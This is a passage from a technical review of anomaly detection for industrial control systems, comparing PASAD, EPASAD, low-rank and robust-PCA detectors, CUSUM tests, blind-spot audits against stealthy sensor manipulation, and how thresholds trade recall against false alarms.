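where *mᵢ* is the midpoint of the normal range in that coordinate and ε is a small safety margin. With radii of 3.0 and 0.3, the departure of 1.0 in the narrow direction scores (1.0/0.3)² = 11.1 and raises an alarm. The ellipse also has only a tenth of the circle's area, so much less abnormal behaviour fits inside it.

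To train EPASAD, the computer searches for the radii of the smallest ellipsoid that contains every normal window. The idea resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but EPASAD's ellipsoid can't tilt, because its axes must follow the shapes from the singular value decomposition. This restriction keeps the extra computing per reading very small.

Maurya and colleagues report that average recall rose by 5.8% on the chemical plant and 9.5% on C-Town, the simulated water network. These are percentage points. Over the seven chemical-plant attacks, recall rose from about 36.9% to 42.7%. On C-Town, where an alarm from any sensor counted as an alarm for the whole network, the other measures improved too:

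| C-Town, 14 attacks | PASAD | EPASAD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64.4% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 54.8% | 64.3% |
| F1 | 59.2% | 67.6% |
| False-positive rate | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Attacks detected | 12 | 14 |
| Average delay on the 12 attacks both detected | 14.7 hours | 10.1 hours |

Readings arrive once an hour, so a false-positive rate of 3.7% still means nearly one false alarm a day. The improvement in delay was also uneven. EPASAD was faster on five of the 12 attacks, equally fast on four, and two to six hours slower on the other three.

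Those three cases contradict the claim by Maurya and colleagues that EPASAD will always do better than PASAD. They attribute the delays to the safety margin, but the ellipsoid's shape can also delay detection without any margin. Suppose the normal windows fill a rectangle that extends 3.0 from the centre in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The smallest circle around it has a radius of 3.01. The smallest ellipse must also reach the corners, so its radii are 4.24 and 0.42. A departure of 3.5 in the wide direction would set off PASAD but not EPASAD. The ellipsoid isn't tighter in every direction, but it is probably the better default because normal data often vary much more in some directions than in others.

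Maurya and colleagues chose the window that suited PASAD best and used it for both detectors, so the comparison is fair to the older method.

### Watching several sensors at once

A plant with 41 sensors needs 41 copies of PASAD, each with its own training, shapes and threshold. False alarms also add up. If 43 independent detectors each had a false-positive rate of 0.09%, at least one would raise a false alarm on almost 4% of readings.

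Maurya and colleagues emphasise that using a separate detector for each sensor has a security advantage, because falsifying one sensor's readings doesn't affect any other sensor's score. But separate detectors don't detect contradictions between sensors.

Aoudi and Almgren's version for several sensors, M-PASAD, addresses the cost. It first rescales every sensor to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then places the sensors' window matrices side by side and finds a single set of shapes for all of them. The computer can do this without storing the combined matrix, because the shapes depend only on

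*C* = *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ + *X*₂*X*₂ᵀ + … + *Xₙ**Xₙ*ᵀ,

which has *L* rows and *L* columns however many sensors there are.

To score new data, M-PASAD merges the readings at each moment into one number, √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *xₙ*²), and treats the resulting sequence as if it came from a single sensor. It has to keep only one matrix of shapes in memory. In tests with up to 1,000 sensors, M-PASAD trained about ten times faster than separate copies of PASAD and consistently scored data faster.

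The evidence on detection is more limited. Aoudi and Almgren tested one stealthy attack and one direct-damage attack on the chemical plant, monitoring all 41 sensors. M-PASAD detected both, and it also detected the stealthy attack from eight sensors that reacted only slightly. As in 2018, the results are plots of the score over time. In the later C-Town comparison that favoured EPASAD, ordinary PASAD also did better than M-PASAD.

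One possible reason is that merging the readings loses information. The merged number doesn't show which sensor changed, or whether it went above or below its average. Aoudi and Almgren derive the formula by matching only the diagonal of *C*, and they cite the accuracy they observed to justify using positive square roots. A single merged window can't in general reproduce everything that several separate windows would add to *C*.

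M-PASAD also doesn't learn how sensors normally relate to one another, because each term in *C* is computed from only one sensor's readings. The shared shapes describe how readings change over time, whereas low-rank methods learn joint directions across sensors.

### Adding up weak evidence

PASAD combines evidence across a whole window of readings. Another non-parametric approach scores each set of readings separately and adds up the scores over time. In *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) tested this approach on a simulated electricity grid with 57 connection points and 80 sensors.

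They recorded 100,000 sets of normal readings and put 2,000 of them aside as a reference. For each of the other 98,000, they added up the distances to its four nearest neighbours in the reference. These sums show how isolated a normal set of readings can be. A new set gets the same kind of sum, and *p* is the share of the normal sums that are larger. The evidence from that moment is

*s* = ln(α/*p*),

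where Kurt and colleagues set α to 0.2. If only 5% of normal sums are larger, *s* is ln 4, or about 1.4. If half are larger, *s* is about −0.9. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, in the manner of the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. In normal operation the evidence averages about −0.6 at each step, so one odd reading soon fades, while a lasting change accumulates.

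When Kurt and colleagues added random false values to the readings, their method performed better than, or about as well as, five other tests. The result is weak evidence about attacks that coordinate false values to leave a grid's residual unchanged, because these values weren't coordinated that way. The simulated grid was also in a steady state, with noise that was independent from one moment to the next. On a real grid, demand changes through the day, and a method that learned one steady state could mistake an ordinary evening peak for an anomaly.

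A parametric test starts with a formula for the data and estimates the unknown values in it. Kurt and colleagues acknowledge, as a general point, that such a test usually has more statistical power when the formula fits. Suppose an attack shifts one known meter by three standard deviations. A test designed for that meter can measure the full shift. The total squared distance over 80 meters rises by only nine on average, less than its normal standard deviation of about 12.6, so a test that uses this total can easily miss the attack. Kurt and colleagues' grid experiment doesn't measure the advantage of parametric tests, because all five competing tests are also non-parametric.

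Detectors can also combine the two approaches. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), also by Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, describes a parametric detector for false data and jamming, in which an attacker obscures the readings with noise. The detector assumes bell-shaped noise and estimates which meters are being attacked and how strongly, which could help operators isolate those meters. If the jamming doesn't fit the assumed form, a separate non-parametric test checks whether the readings still follow their expected distribution.

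### Choosing the window

The best window length for PASAD depends on the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Aoudi and Almgren used a longer window for the stealthy attack than for the direct-damage one, because subtle changes take more readings to detect. The operator would have to choose one length or run several detectors in parallel, each with its own false alarms.

Maurya and colleagues found no general rule in the 2018 paper for choosing the length, so they tried a range of lengths. The best were 500 readings for the chemical plant and 50 for C-Town. Judging which length works best requires attacks, so they probably used the same attacks to choose the lengths as they used for the test. Operators of a plant without recorded attacks might choose a less effective length.

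These lengths may explain part of the low recall. The chemical-plant attacks lasted eight hours, and for the first five hours a 500-reading window still contained some normal readings. After an attack on C-Town ends, a 50-reading window still contains some attacked readings for two days. An alarm in that period counts as false, even though the attack caused it.

### When the plant changes its routine

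PASAD's training recording should cover at least one full cycle of the process, and preferably several. If the plant later enters a mode that was missing from the recording, PASAD may treat it as a departure.

Including every mode creates a different problem, because PASAD has only one centre. Suppose the windows from two modes are near 0 and 10 on one coordinate and the plant spends equal time in each. The centre is at 5, where the plant almost never operates, and the threshold must allow a distance of at least 5 to include both modes. PASAD then treats everything between them as normal. EPASAD has the same problem because its single ellipsoid must also surround both groups. A separate detector for each mode would avoid this if the current mode could be identified reliably.

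According to Aoudi and Almgren, PASAD and M-PASAD are trained once and need retraining only if a sensor's behaviour changes, for example after engineers alter a controller's logic. For rare legitimate events such as an emergency stop, which might happen once in five years, the researchers suggest a separate list of exceptions. This list would reduce false alarms, but plant operators would need to confirm that an emergency stop was genuine before ignoring the alarm.

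## How do low-rank detectors work, and where are they blind?

PASAD follows each sensor through time, whereas a low-rank method checks how well the readings of all the sensors at one moment fit together. The low-rank method assumes that normal readings vary in only a few joint directions, and the rank is the number of those directions.

### Many sensors, few causes

A plant usually has far more sensors than independently varying quantities. When the water tank's pump starts, the flow, the pump's power and the pressure in the outlet pipe rise together. If three underlying quantities drive 50 sensors linearly, the readings can vary in only three directions, apart from noise. Control loops often reduce the variation further by holding some quantities nearly constant.

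Straight lines are only an approximation. For example, the pressure lost along a pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow. A straight line drawn between flows of 4 and 6 predicts a loss of 26 units at a flow of 5, where the true loss is 25. A line drawn between flows of 0 and 10 predicts a loss of 50 at the same flow. A low-rank method therefore suits a plant that stays near one operating point better than one that often starts and stops.

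### Two meters on one pipe

Suppose two flow meters measure the same pipe, in cubic metres an hour, with no branch between them. Normal readings lie on the line where both values are equal. A reading of (5, 5) is on the line, so its residual is 0. The nearest point on the line to (5, 4) is (4.5, 4.5), which leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5) and a residual of

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71.

Now suppose the true flow is 5 but both meters show 7. The reading (7, 7) is on the line, so its residual is again 0. Neither a lower threshold nor a longer recording from the same two meters would help. This is a simple case of the older result about electricity grids, in which false readings that agree with one another leave the residual unchanged.

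An independent third measurement can reveal the change. If the pipe fills a tank with a floor of ten square metres and a closed outlet, a flow of 5 raises the level by half a metre an hour. Engineers can convert that rise into a flow and add it as a third value. The reading becomes (7, 7, 5), and its residual from the line where all three values are equal is 1.63. This works only if the attacker can't also change the level reading.

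### Project, subtract, compare

A principal-component detector applies the same geometry to any number of sensors. Engineers first rescale the sensors, because otherwise a tank level in millimetres would outweigh a valve position that is either 0 or 1. Singular value decomposition, which PASAD applies to windows from one sensor, then finds the directions in which the sensors vary most. If μ is the average normal reading and the columns of *P* are the leading *r* directions, the detector splits a new reading *x* into a part that fits and a residual:

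*x̂* = μ + *PP*ᵀ(*x* − μ)

*e* = *x* − *x̂*.

The detector raises an alarm when ‖*e*‖² > θ. In the earlier example of a pump's flow and power, the odd reading (1.5, −1.5) leaves a residual of 2.12, more than six times the normal standard deviation of 0.32 in that direction. The ordinary reading (1.5, 1.5) leaves no residual.

But (15, 15) leaves no residual either, although both values are 15 standard deviations above average. Engineers often add a second score for such cases, the squared Mahalanobis distance along the directions the model keeps:

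*T*² = Σᵢ *zᵢ*² / λᵢ,

where *zᵢ* is the movement along direction *i* and λᵢ the normal variance in that direction. For (15, 15), *T*² is 450/1.9, or about 237. A false reading that respects the relations between sensors and also stays within their normal range gets a low value on both scores.

A common rule is to keep enough directions to explain a set share of the variance, such as 95%. Changes along a kept direction never affect the residual, so keeping more directions gives an attacker more ways to alter the data without affecting it. However, keeping too few leaves ordinary variation in the residual, and the threshold has to be higher to allow for it.

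### Separating normal readings from errors

Ordinary principal components are sensitive to bad training data. Suppose the two flow meters record 1,000 normal readings that rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 1. Adding one reading in which the first meter is wrong by 100 turns the leading direction from 45 degrees to within six degrees of the first meter's axis. A normal rise of one unit in both meters then leaves a residual of 0.9.

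Robust principal component analysis tries to remove such errors before it learns the directions. It splits the table of training readings, *M*, into two tables:

*M* = *L* + *S*.

*L* is the low-rank part, which represents the normal behaviour of the plant. *S* is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, and the rest represent errors or attacks. Here is a split for the two meters and the flow calculated from the tank level:

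| Moment | Recorded, *M* | Normal part, *L* | Errors, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 9, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 5, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only the two meters, the third row would be (4, 9), and the row would not show which meter was wrong. With three values, the explanation with the fewest errors is that the second meter is wrong. But if two of the three measurements agreed on a false value, preferring the fewest errors would put the correct one in *S*.

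Searching directly for the lowest rank and the fewest errors is impractical for large tables. Principal component pursuit solves an easier problem instead:

minimise ‖*L*‖∗ + λ‖*S*‖₁, subject to *L* + *S* = *M*.

Here ‖*L*‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of *L*, and reducing it tends to eliminate weak directions. ‖*S*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *S*, and reducing it tends to set small entries to zero. The weight λ determines how readily the method treats something as an error.

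A standard solver, the augmented Lagrangian method, alternates between the two tables. It holds *S* fixed and shrinks every singular value of what remains by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 1, singular values of 10, 4 and 0.5 become 9, 3 and 0, which removes one direction. It then holds *L* fixed and shrinks each entry of *S* in the same way. After each round, it adds a correction for any remaining gap between *L* + *S* and *M*, so the shrinking doesn't distort the final answer.

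The equation has no term for ordinary sensor noise, so all of it must go into *L* or *S*. Some versions add a third term for noise. Others arrange the data in tables with more than two dimensions, such as sensor, hour and day, and look for errors that are rare and smooth over time.

### RAD and CatchAll

In *Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla (2020) used this split to build RAD (Robust Anomaly Detection). They argue that nobody can be sure a working plant was free of faults and attacks while it recorded the training data, so RAD trains on unlabelled recordings that may contain both. RAD was built at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, where researchers later developed EPASAD.

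After the split, RAD takes the directions of *L* as the columns of a matrix *A* and projects every training reading onto them. It then finds the geometric median *m* of the projections, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A median resists errors much better than an average does. For flows of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100, the average is 24 and the median is 5. The score of a new reading is

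*s*(*x*) = ‖*m* − *AA*ᵀ*x*‖,

and the threshold is the largest distance from *m* to any row of the cleaned table *L*. An error that the split has moved into *S* therefore doesn't raise the threshold, whereas a single error that stays in *L* can.

RAD's score has a weakness that its use of many sensors might obscure. It measures distance inside the normal directions and discards the residual outside them. Suppose the two flow meters normally read between 2 and 8, with a median of (5, 5). RAD's threshold is then 4.24, and the scores are:

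| Reading | Residual | RAD's score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4), a small disagreement | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (9, 1), a large disagreement | 5.66 | 0 |
| (7, 7), a shared error within the normal range | 0 | 2.83 |
| (12, 12), a shared error outside the normal range | 0 | 9.90 |

RAD would catch (12, 12), which the residual misses, but it would treat (9, 1) as perfectly normal. In a real plant, a large change to one sensor usually moves the reading partly along the normal directions, so RAD can still raise an alarm, but the contradiction with the other sensors adds nothing to the score. RAD's boundary is also a sphere, so it is probably loose in the same way as PASAD's. Maurya and colleagues list a multi-sensor version of their ellipsoid as future work.

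Scoring takes little computation. For *d* sensors and *r* directions, the two matrix multiplications take about 2*dr* steps, or 1,836 for SWaT. Dutta and colleagues treat *r* as a constant and conclude that time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of sensors. They calculate that the detector needs 1,404 bytes of memory for a plant with 31 sensors, or 702 on a controller that stores each number in two bytes. Training takes much more computation. Splitting the SWaT data took 5,970 rounds on a table of about 23 million values.

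They trained RAD on three recordings, all of which included attacks:

| Recording | Readings | Sensors and actuators | Under attack | Directions in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 449,919 | 51 | 12% | 18 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 4,801 | 41 | 17% | 24 |
| Power-distribution testbed | 12,310 | 31 | 1.5% | 9 |

For the chemical plant, *L* kept more than half of the possible directions, not just a few. Noise may be part of the reason, since the split had to put it somewhere. The ranks also varied, which makes it doubtful that *r* would stay constant as a plant added sensors.

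Dutta and colleagues report their results as plots of the anomaly score during two attacks on SWaT, two on the chemical plant and one on the power testbed. RAD's score reached the threshold in all five attacks, but only just touched it on the power testbed. PASAD missed four of the attacks and detected the other late. In a further test, they added noise and bursts of errors to the chemical plant's training data. RAD still detected the one attack they tried, but PASAD's score stayed below its threshold.

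These plots are reasonable evidence that RAD can learn from contaminated data, but they contain no precision, recall, F1 or false-positive rate. The five attacks include only two of SWaT's 36. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts PASAD at a disadvantage, because PASAD assumes clean training data. The comparison doesn't show which detector would do better after training on a clean recording. It also omits an ordinary principal-component detector, which might have coped with contamination too, as a low-rank method did in tests by Ozbek and colleagues.

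The two SWaT attacks in the plots were not especially subtle either. In both, the tank's level reading went above its permitted maximum, so a fixed limit might have detected them. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that learns only each sensor's minimum and maximum, then doubles that range to allow for variation. It detected 23 of the 36 attacks.

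Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla (2021) presented *CatchAll*, a robust low-rank detector with the same goals as RAD and nearly the same title. Like RAD, it learns without labels, tolerates some corruption in the training data and needs computation proportional to the number of sensors. They report that it outperformed existing detectors on several real-world datasets. Given the overlap, it is safer to count RAD and *CatchAll* as one line of work than as two independent confirmations.

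Low-rank ideas have since spread to neural networks. *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to locate anomalies as well as detect them. An operator can't tell from RAD's single distance which sensor to inspect.

### Auditing a detector for blind spots

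To apply the two-meter example to a plant with dozens of sensors, operators need to know where the detector has blind spots and whether they matter. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues developed a way to check this in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*. They used data from 2,205 operating cycles of a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 measurement channels. Five summary figures per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, give 85 values for each cycle.

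Four prediction tasks estimate the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator from these values. The assumed attacker can falsify a few channels and wants to make a worn part look healthy. A principal-component detector measures how far the same values depart from normal in the eight directions where normal cycles vary least, and does not use the other 77 directions.

The low-rank detector mentioned earlier flagged 82.8% of random single-channel errors, with a false-positive rate of only 3.2%. But it was blind, to first order, on 64.7% of the task-subset pairs that Chebolu and colleagues checked, where each subset contained one to four channels. "To first order" means that some very small coordinated change would alter the prediction while leaving the residual almost exactly the same. A larger change might still be detectable.

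The two flow meters show how one detector can produce both figures. A random error in one meter always breaks the agreement between them, so the detector looks excellent in tests that use random single-channel errors. Those tests never include an error shared by both meters, which would leave the agreement intact.

Whether a blind spot matters depends on how the plant uses the readings. A shared error in two water meters changes a customer's bill if the company charges for total flow, but it doesn't affect a leak check that uses only the difference between the meters. The audit therefore measures visibility separately for each task. Visibility is the least evidence a manipulation must leave in the detector per unit of harm to the prediction, and a value of zero means the detector is blind to first order. For one pair of channels on the rig, visibility varied by a factor of more than 450 across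 the four tasks, even with the same detector.

Keeping the full residual, with all 85 directions, removed every blind pair, but it also turned the score into an ordinary distance from the average reading, as in k-means with one centre. For the two flow meters, (7, 7) now scores 2.83, its distance from the average of (5, 5), instead of zero. It still raises no alarm, because normal readings can be as far as 4.24 from the average. The small disagreement (5, 4) scores only 1 and is harder to detect than before. Removing exact blind spots can therefore make a detector less sensitive to broken relations.

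Poor visibility does not guarantee that an attack will go undetected. In a separate test on one- and two-channel subsets, none of them exactly blind, Chebolu and colleagues aimed manipulations at particular predictions. The detector still flagged a median of 49% of them. These manipulations made a part look healthier than it was in 12% to 17% of cases, including those that raised an alarm, compared with 5% to 7% for manipulations designed only to be hard to detect.

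The measure's main use is to decide what to check first. Chebolu and colleagues set aside 680 cases, each with a subset of channels, a task and one operating state. They counted a case as a verified failure if a manipulation in a full test made a worn part look healthier without raising an alarm. There were 94 such failures. They compared several orders in which a defender might check the cases, and the table gives the median number of failures found across five splits of the data:

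| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Strongest effect on the prediction | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Least visible for the harm done | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking by visibility is clearly better than random order when a defender has time for only a few checks. By 100 checks the two orders perform almost equally well, probably because each split had only about 136 cases on average. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the channels affect the prediction, did about as well as visibility throughout. Unlike the simpler ranking, the visibility measure also identifies the directions that the detector monitors too weakly. It takes about 85 microseconds per subset, roughly a seventieth of the time a full test takes.

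A low value is a reason to investigate but not an estimate of risk, because the measure had almost no correlation with the harm done (−0.075) across all the operating states and manipulations on the rig. The defender also needs a clear definition of harm. Defining harm was easy for these four predictions but would take more work in a plant where the same reading controls a pump, triggers a safety alarm and appears on an operator's screen.

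The neural detectors in the same audit had no exact blind spots, but how visible manipulations were to them varied widely. For GDN, the highest visibility was nearly 400,000 times the lowest, and TranAD had a similar range. On every split, each detector had at least 24 combinations of task and channels that were vulnerable to a targeted manipulation.

Chebolu and colleagues also audited a linear detector for crop data with five sources (rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser and acreage). Of the 31 possible subsets, six had a harmful blind spot. Checking fertiliser directly reduced that number to two, and adding a check on acreage eliminated the rest. These checks serve the same purpose as the tank level in the example with two flow meters.

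## How is sensitivity traded against false alarms?

Every detector described so far needs a threshold, and moving it trades recall against false alarms. Plant staff can handle only so many false alarms, and that limit often determines how small a manipulation the detector can catch.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose noise moves the water tank's level reading with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and an attacker adds two centimetres to every reading. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than a set distance above the level its model predicts. With bell-shaped noise and one reading a second, four thresholds give these results:

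| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms in a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 84% | 15.9% | 13,708 |
| 2 cm | 50% | 2.3% | 1,966 |
| 3 cm | 16% | 0.13% | 117 |
| 4 cm | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3 |

None of these thresholds gives both high recall and a tolerable number of false alarms, because the noise is too large compared with the manipulation. A better anomaly score can improve both. If the noise is independent from one second to the next, averaging four readings halves it. A threshold of 1.5 centimetres on the average would then keep the false-positive rate at 0.13% and raise recall from 16% to 84%, but delay detection by a few seconds.

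At one reading a second, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 864 false alarms a day, or six every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance for the process industries, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console and rates more than two as poor. It assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. The target covers every alarm on the console, including ordinary ones for high pressure or low level. Even if the anomaly detector used the whole allowance of 144 alarms a day, its false-positive rate would have to stay below about 0.17%. Software can group consecutive flagged readings into one alarm, so operators may see fewer alarms than there are flagged readings.

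Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which sounded 300 to 400 times a day. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would add more than twice that many.

### Why most alarms can be false

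A short formula gives the precision for any share of attacks. Let *p* be the share of readings under attack, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* readings, *pN* are attacked, and the detector flags *RpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are normal, and it flags *F*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

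A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.48 if 1% of readings are attacked. If 0.1% are attacked, precision falls to 0.08, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. At a plant with one 1,000-second attack a year, precision would be about 0.003.

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

real alarms : false alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*R* / *F*].

Once recall is high, raising it further does little for precision, because recall can't exceed 1. When 0.1% of readings are attacked and the false-positive rate is 1%, raising recall from 0.9 to 1 increases precision only from 0.083 to 0.091. Keeping recall at 0.9 and cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% increases precision to 0.47. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about intrusion detectors in general and concluded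 that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's error rates without accounting for how rare attacks are.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

Plant operators without recorded attacks can't measure recall, but they can choose a threshold for the false-alarm rate they will accept. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a neural detector tested on SWaT, uses the common percentile rule and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of its validation scores. If later normal readings resemble the validation data, about 1% of them will raise a false alarm. Choosing the threshold on the test data instead can overstate a detector's performance.

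A low false-alarm target also requires a long recording. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the largest of *n* independent normal scores, much as PASAD does. The chance that the true false-positive rate is still above *F* is

(1 − *F*)ⁿ,

because all *n* scores must happen to miss the top share *F* of the distribution. With 150 scores, there is a 22% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 scores, and a target of 0.1% takes 2,995. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), which deals with images of industrial products, likewise finds that 150 normal images cannot support a 95% guarantee of a 1% false-positive rate.

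These figures assume independent scores, but readings taken a second apart are far from independent. If the tank's scores are effectively independent only when taken at least ten minutes apart, collecting 2,995 independent scores would take nearly three weeks. SWaT's seven normal days would supply about 1,000, which leaves a 36% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. Recording the tank ten times a second would add hardly any evidence, because the extra scores would not be independent.

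### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

CUSUM, the cumulative-sum test, keeps the kind of running total described earlier, but of residuals. It subtracts a fixed allowance *b* from each residual *r*(*t*) before adding it:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*) − *b*).

The detector raises an alarm when the running total *S*(*t*) exceeds a threshold *h*, and the total usually restarts from zero. Suppose the readings deviate by a steady 0.6, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. Each step adds 0.1, so the alarm comes after about 50 steps. A deviation of 1.0 would add 0.5 a step and raise the alarm after about ten. A second total can track deviations in the opposite direction.

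The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. A larger one drains the total faster in normal operation, which reduces false alarms, but it also removes more of the evidence left by a slow change. A standard approximation shows the size of both effects for independent bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one and a threshold of 5:

| Shift in the readings | Readings until an alarm, allowance 0.5 | Readings until an alarm, allowance 0.75 |
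|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 938 | 9,230 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 142 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 5 |

At one reading per second, the larger allowance lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 16 minutes to more than two and a half hours. It barely delays detection of a large shift but nearly quadruples the delay for the smallest one. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the engineer most wants to catch. No other test with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift sooner. But an engineer who expects attackers rather than worn parts has no obvious shift to choose.

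CUSUM catches small shifts faster than a test on single readings, but it is slower on large ones. To match CUSUM's 938 readings between false alarms, a single-reading test needs a threshold of 3.07. It then takes about 52 readings to catch a shift of 1.0, compared with ten for CUSUM. For a shift of 4.0, the single-reading test usually raises an alarm on the first reading, while CUSUM takes about two.

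Raising CUSUM's threshold often reduces false alarms by a much larger factor than it increases detection delay. In this example, going from 5 to 8 increases the average time between false alarms about twentyfold, from 938 readings to about 19,100, while the delay for a shift of 1.0 grows only from ten readings to 16. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which also accumulates evidence over time, proves limits on false alarms, missed attacks and average delay. A higher threshold improves the false-alarm guarantee but weakens the other two, and the limit on average delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

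Engineers often describe a test by its average run length, the mean number of normal readings before a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is 1 divided by this number, according to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017). A formula gives the right threshold for a chi-squared test, but none exists for CUSUM, because its total depends on everything since the last restart. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) therefore approximates CUSUM as a Markov chain, which moves between a limited number of states with known probabilities. Engineers can make the approximation as accurate as they like, but it depends on a correct model of the noise.

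### Measuring the damage an undetected attack can do

Recall on a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adjusting to the threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), on a water-treatment testbed that controls acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. They set a single-reading test and CUSUM to the same false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both caught a false acidity reading, but only CUSUM caught an attack in which a pump kept running despite commands to stop. CUSUM also easily caught several random attacks, so its recall on this list was perfect.

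But an attacker with full knowledge of the detector might choose a manipulation that stays below the threshold. By definition, recall against such an attacker is zero for every detector, so it can't show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues proposed to compare two other quantities:

- the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, in a quantity that matters for safety;
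- the expected time between false alarms, estimated by dividing the length of a normal recording by the number of false alarms in it.

Plotting the damage an undetected attacker can do against the time between false alarms, for many thresholds, gives a curve for each detector. The better detector allows less damage for the same time between false alarms. An attacker who stays below the threshold has to imitate normal behaviour, which can limit the damage even if no alarm sounds.

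The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-positive rate. An operator can understand "one false alarm every three hours" without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. This measure also suits CUSUM, because CUSUM can accumulate evidence over several readings instead of testing each one separately.

Urbina and colleagues used the method in three settings. On the testbed, they examined how far undetected attacks could push the real water level above the reported one. With the single-reading test, a lot of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms. If false alarms arrive at random, that count is compatible with a true average time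 between alarms of about one to 13 hours.

The plant model also affected how long an undetected attacker needed to bring the acidity to a damaging level. This took more than five minutes with a detailed nonlinear model of the acidity, and less than three minutes with two simpler models. No model could prevent it indefinitely.

The second setting was a large working water facility in the United States, where Urbina and colleagues had recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic. They couldn't attack it, so they calculated how far false readings could depart from the recorded ones. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the single-reading test for the same time between false alarms. Predicting a signal from both its own past and a closely correlated signal also worked better than using its past alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. This result came from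 one pair of signals with a correlation of 0.9996, and few sensors in a plant will be so closely correlated with another.

Changing a plant's controller can make the plant harder to damage without any change to its detector. In a simulation of grid frequency, an attacker sent false commands to equipment, and the detector monitored only their effects. A controller that responded only to the current error left a lasting deviation in frequency. One that also added up past errors brought the frequency back to normal, although the temporary deviation could still be large. The second controller gave no such protection against false sensor readings.

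These curves complement recall rather than replace it. Recall on a fixed list is a sensible test for attacks that resemble the list, and because it has no units, researchers can compare it across plants. Damage per minute has to be defined for each plant, and a metre of water can't be compared with a change in acidity. The damage estimate also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for the worst case, so a weak search makes a detector look safer than it is. But few attackers know the detector completely, so the true worst case may be much worse than what most intruders could do. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant to any state without changing the residuals, whatever the threshold.

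Where the threshold limits the damage an attack can do, lowering it may add few false alarms. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), the bound on an attack's effect falls linearly as the threshold falls. The study simulated 1,000 randomly drawn systems, starting from the threshold that guarantees no false alarms. In many of them, lowering the threshold to 75% of that level did not significantly increase false alarms, probably because the worst possible combination of disturbances seldom occurs.

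### A detector with guarantees on both errors

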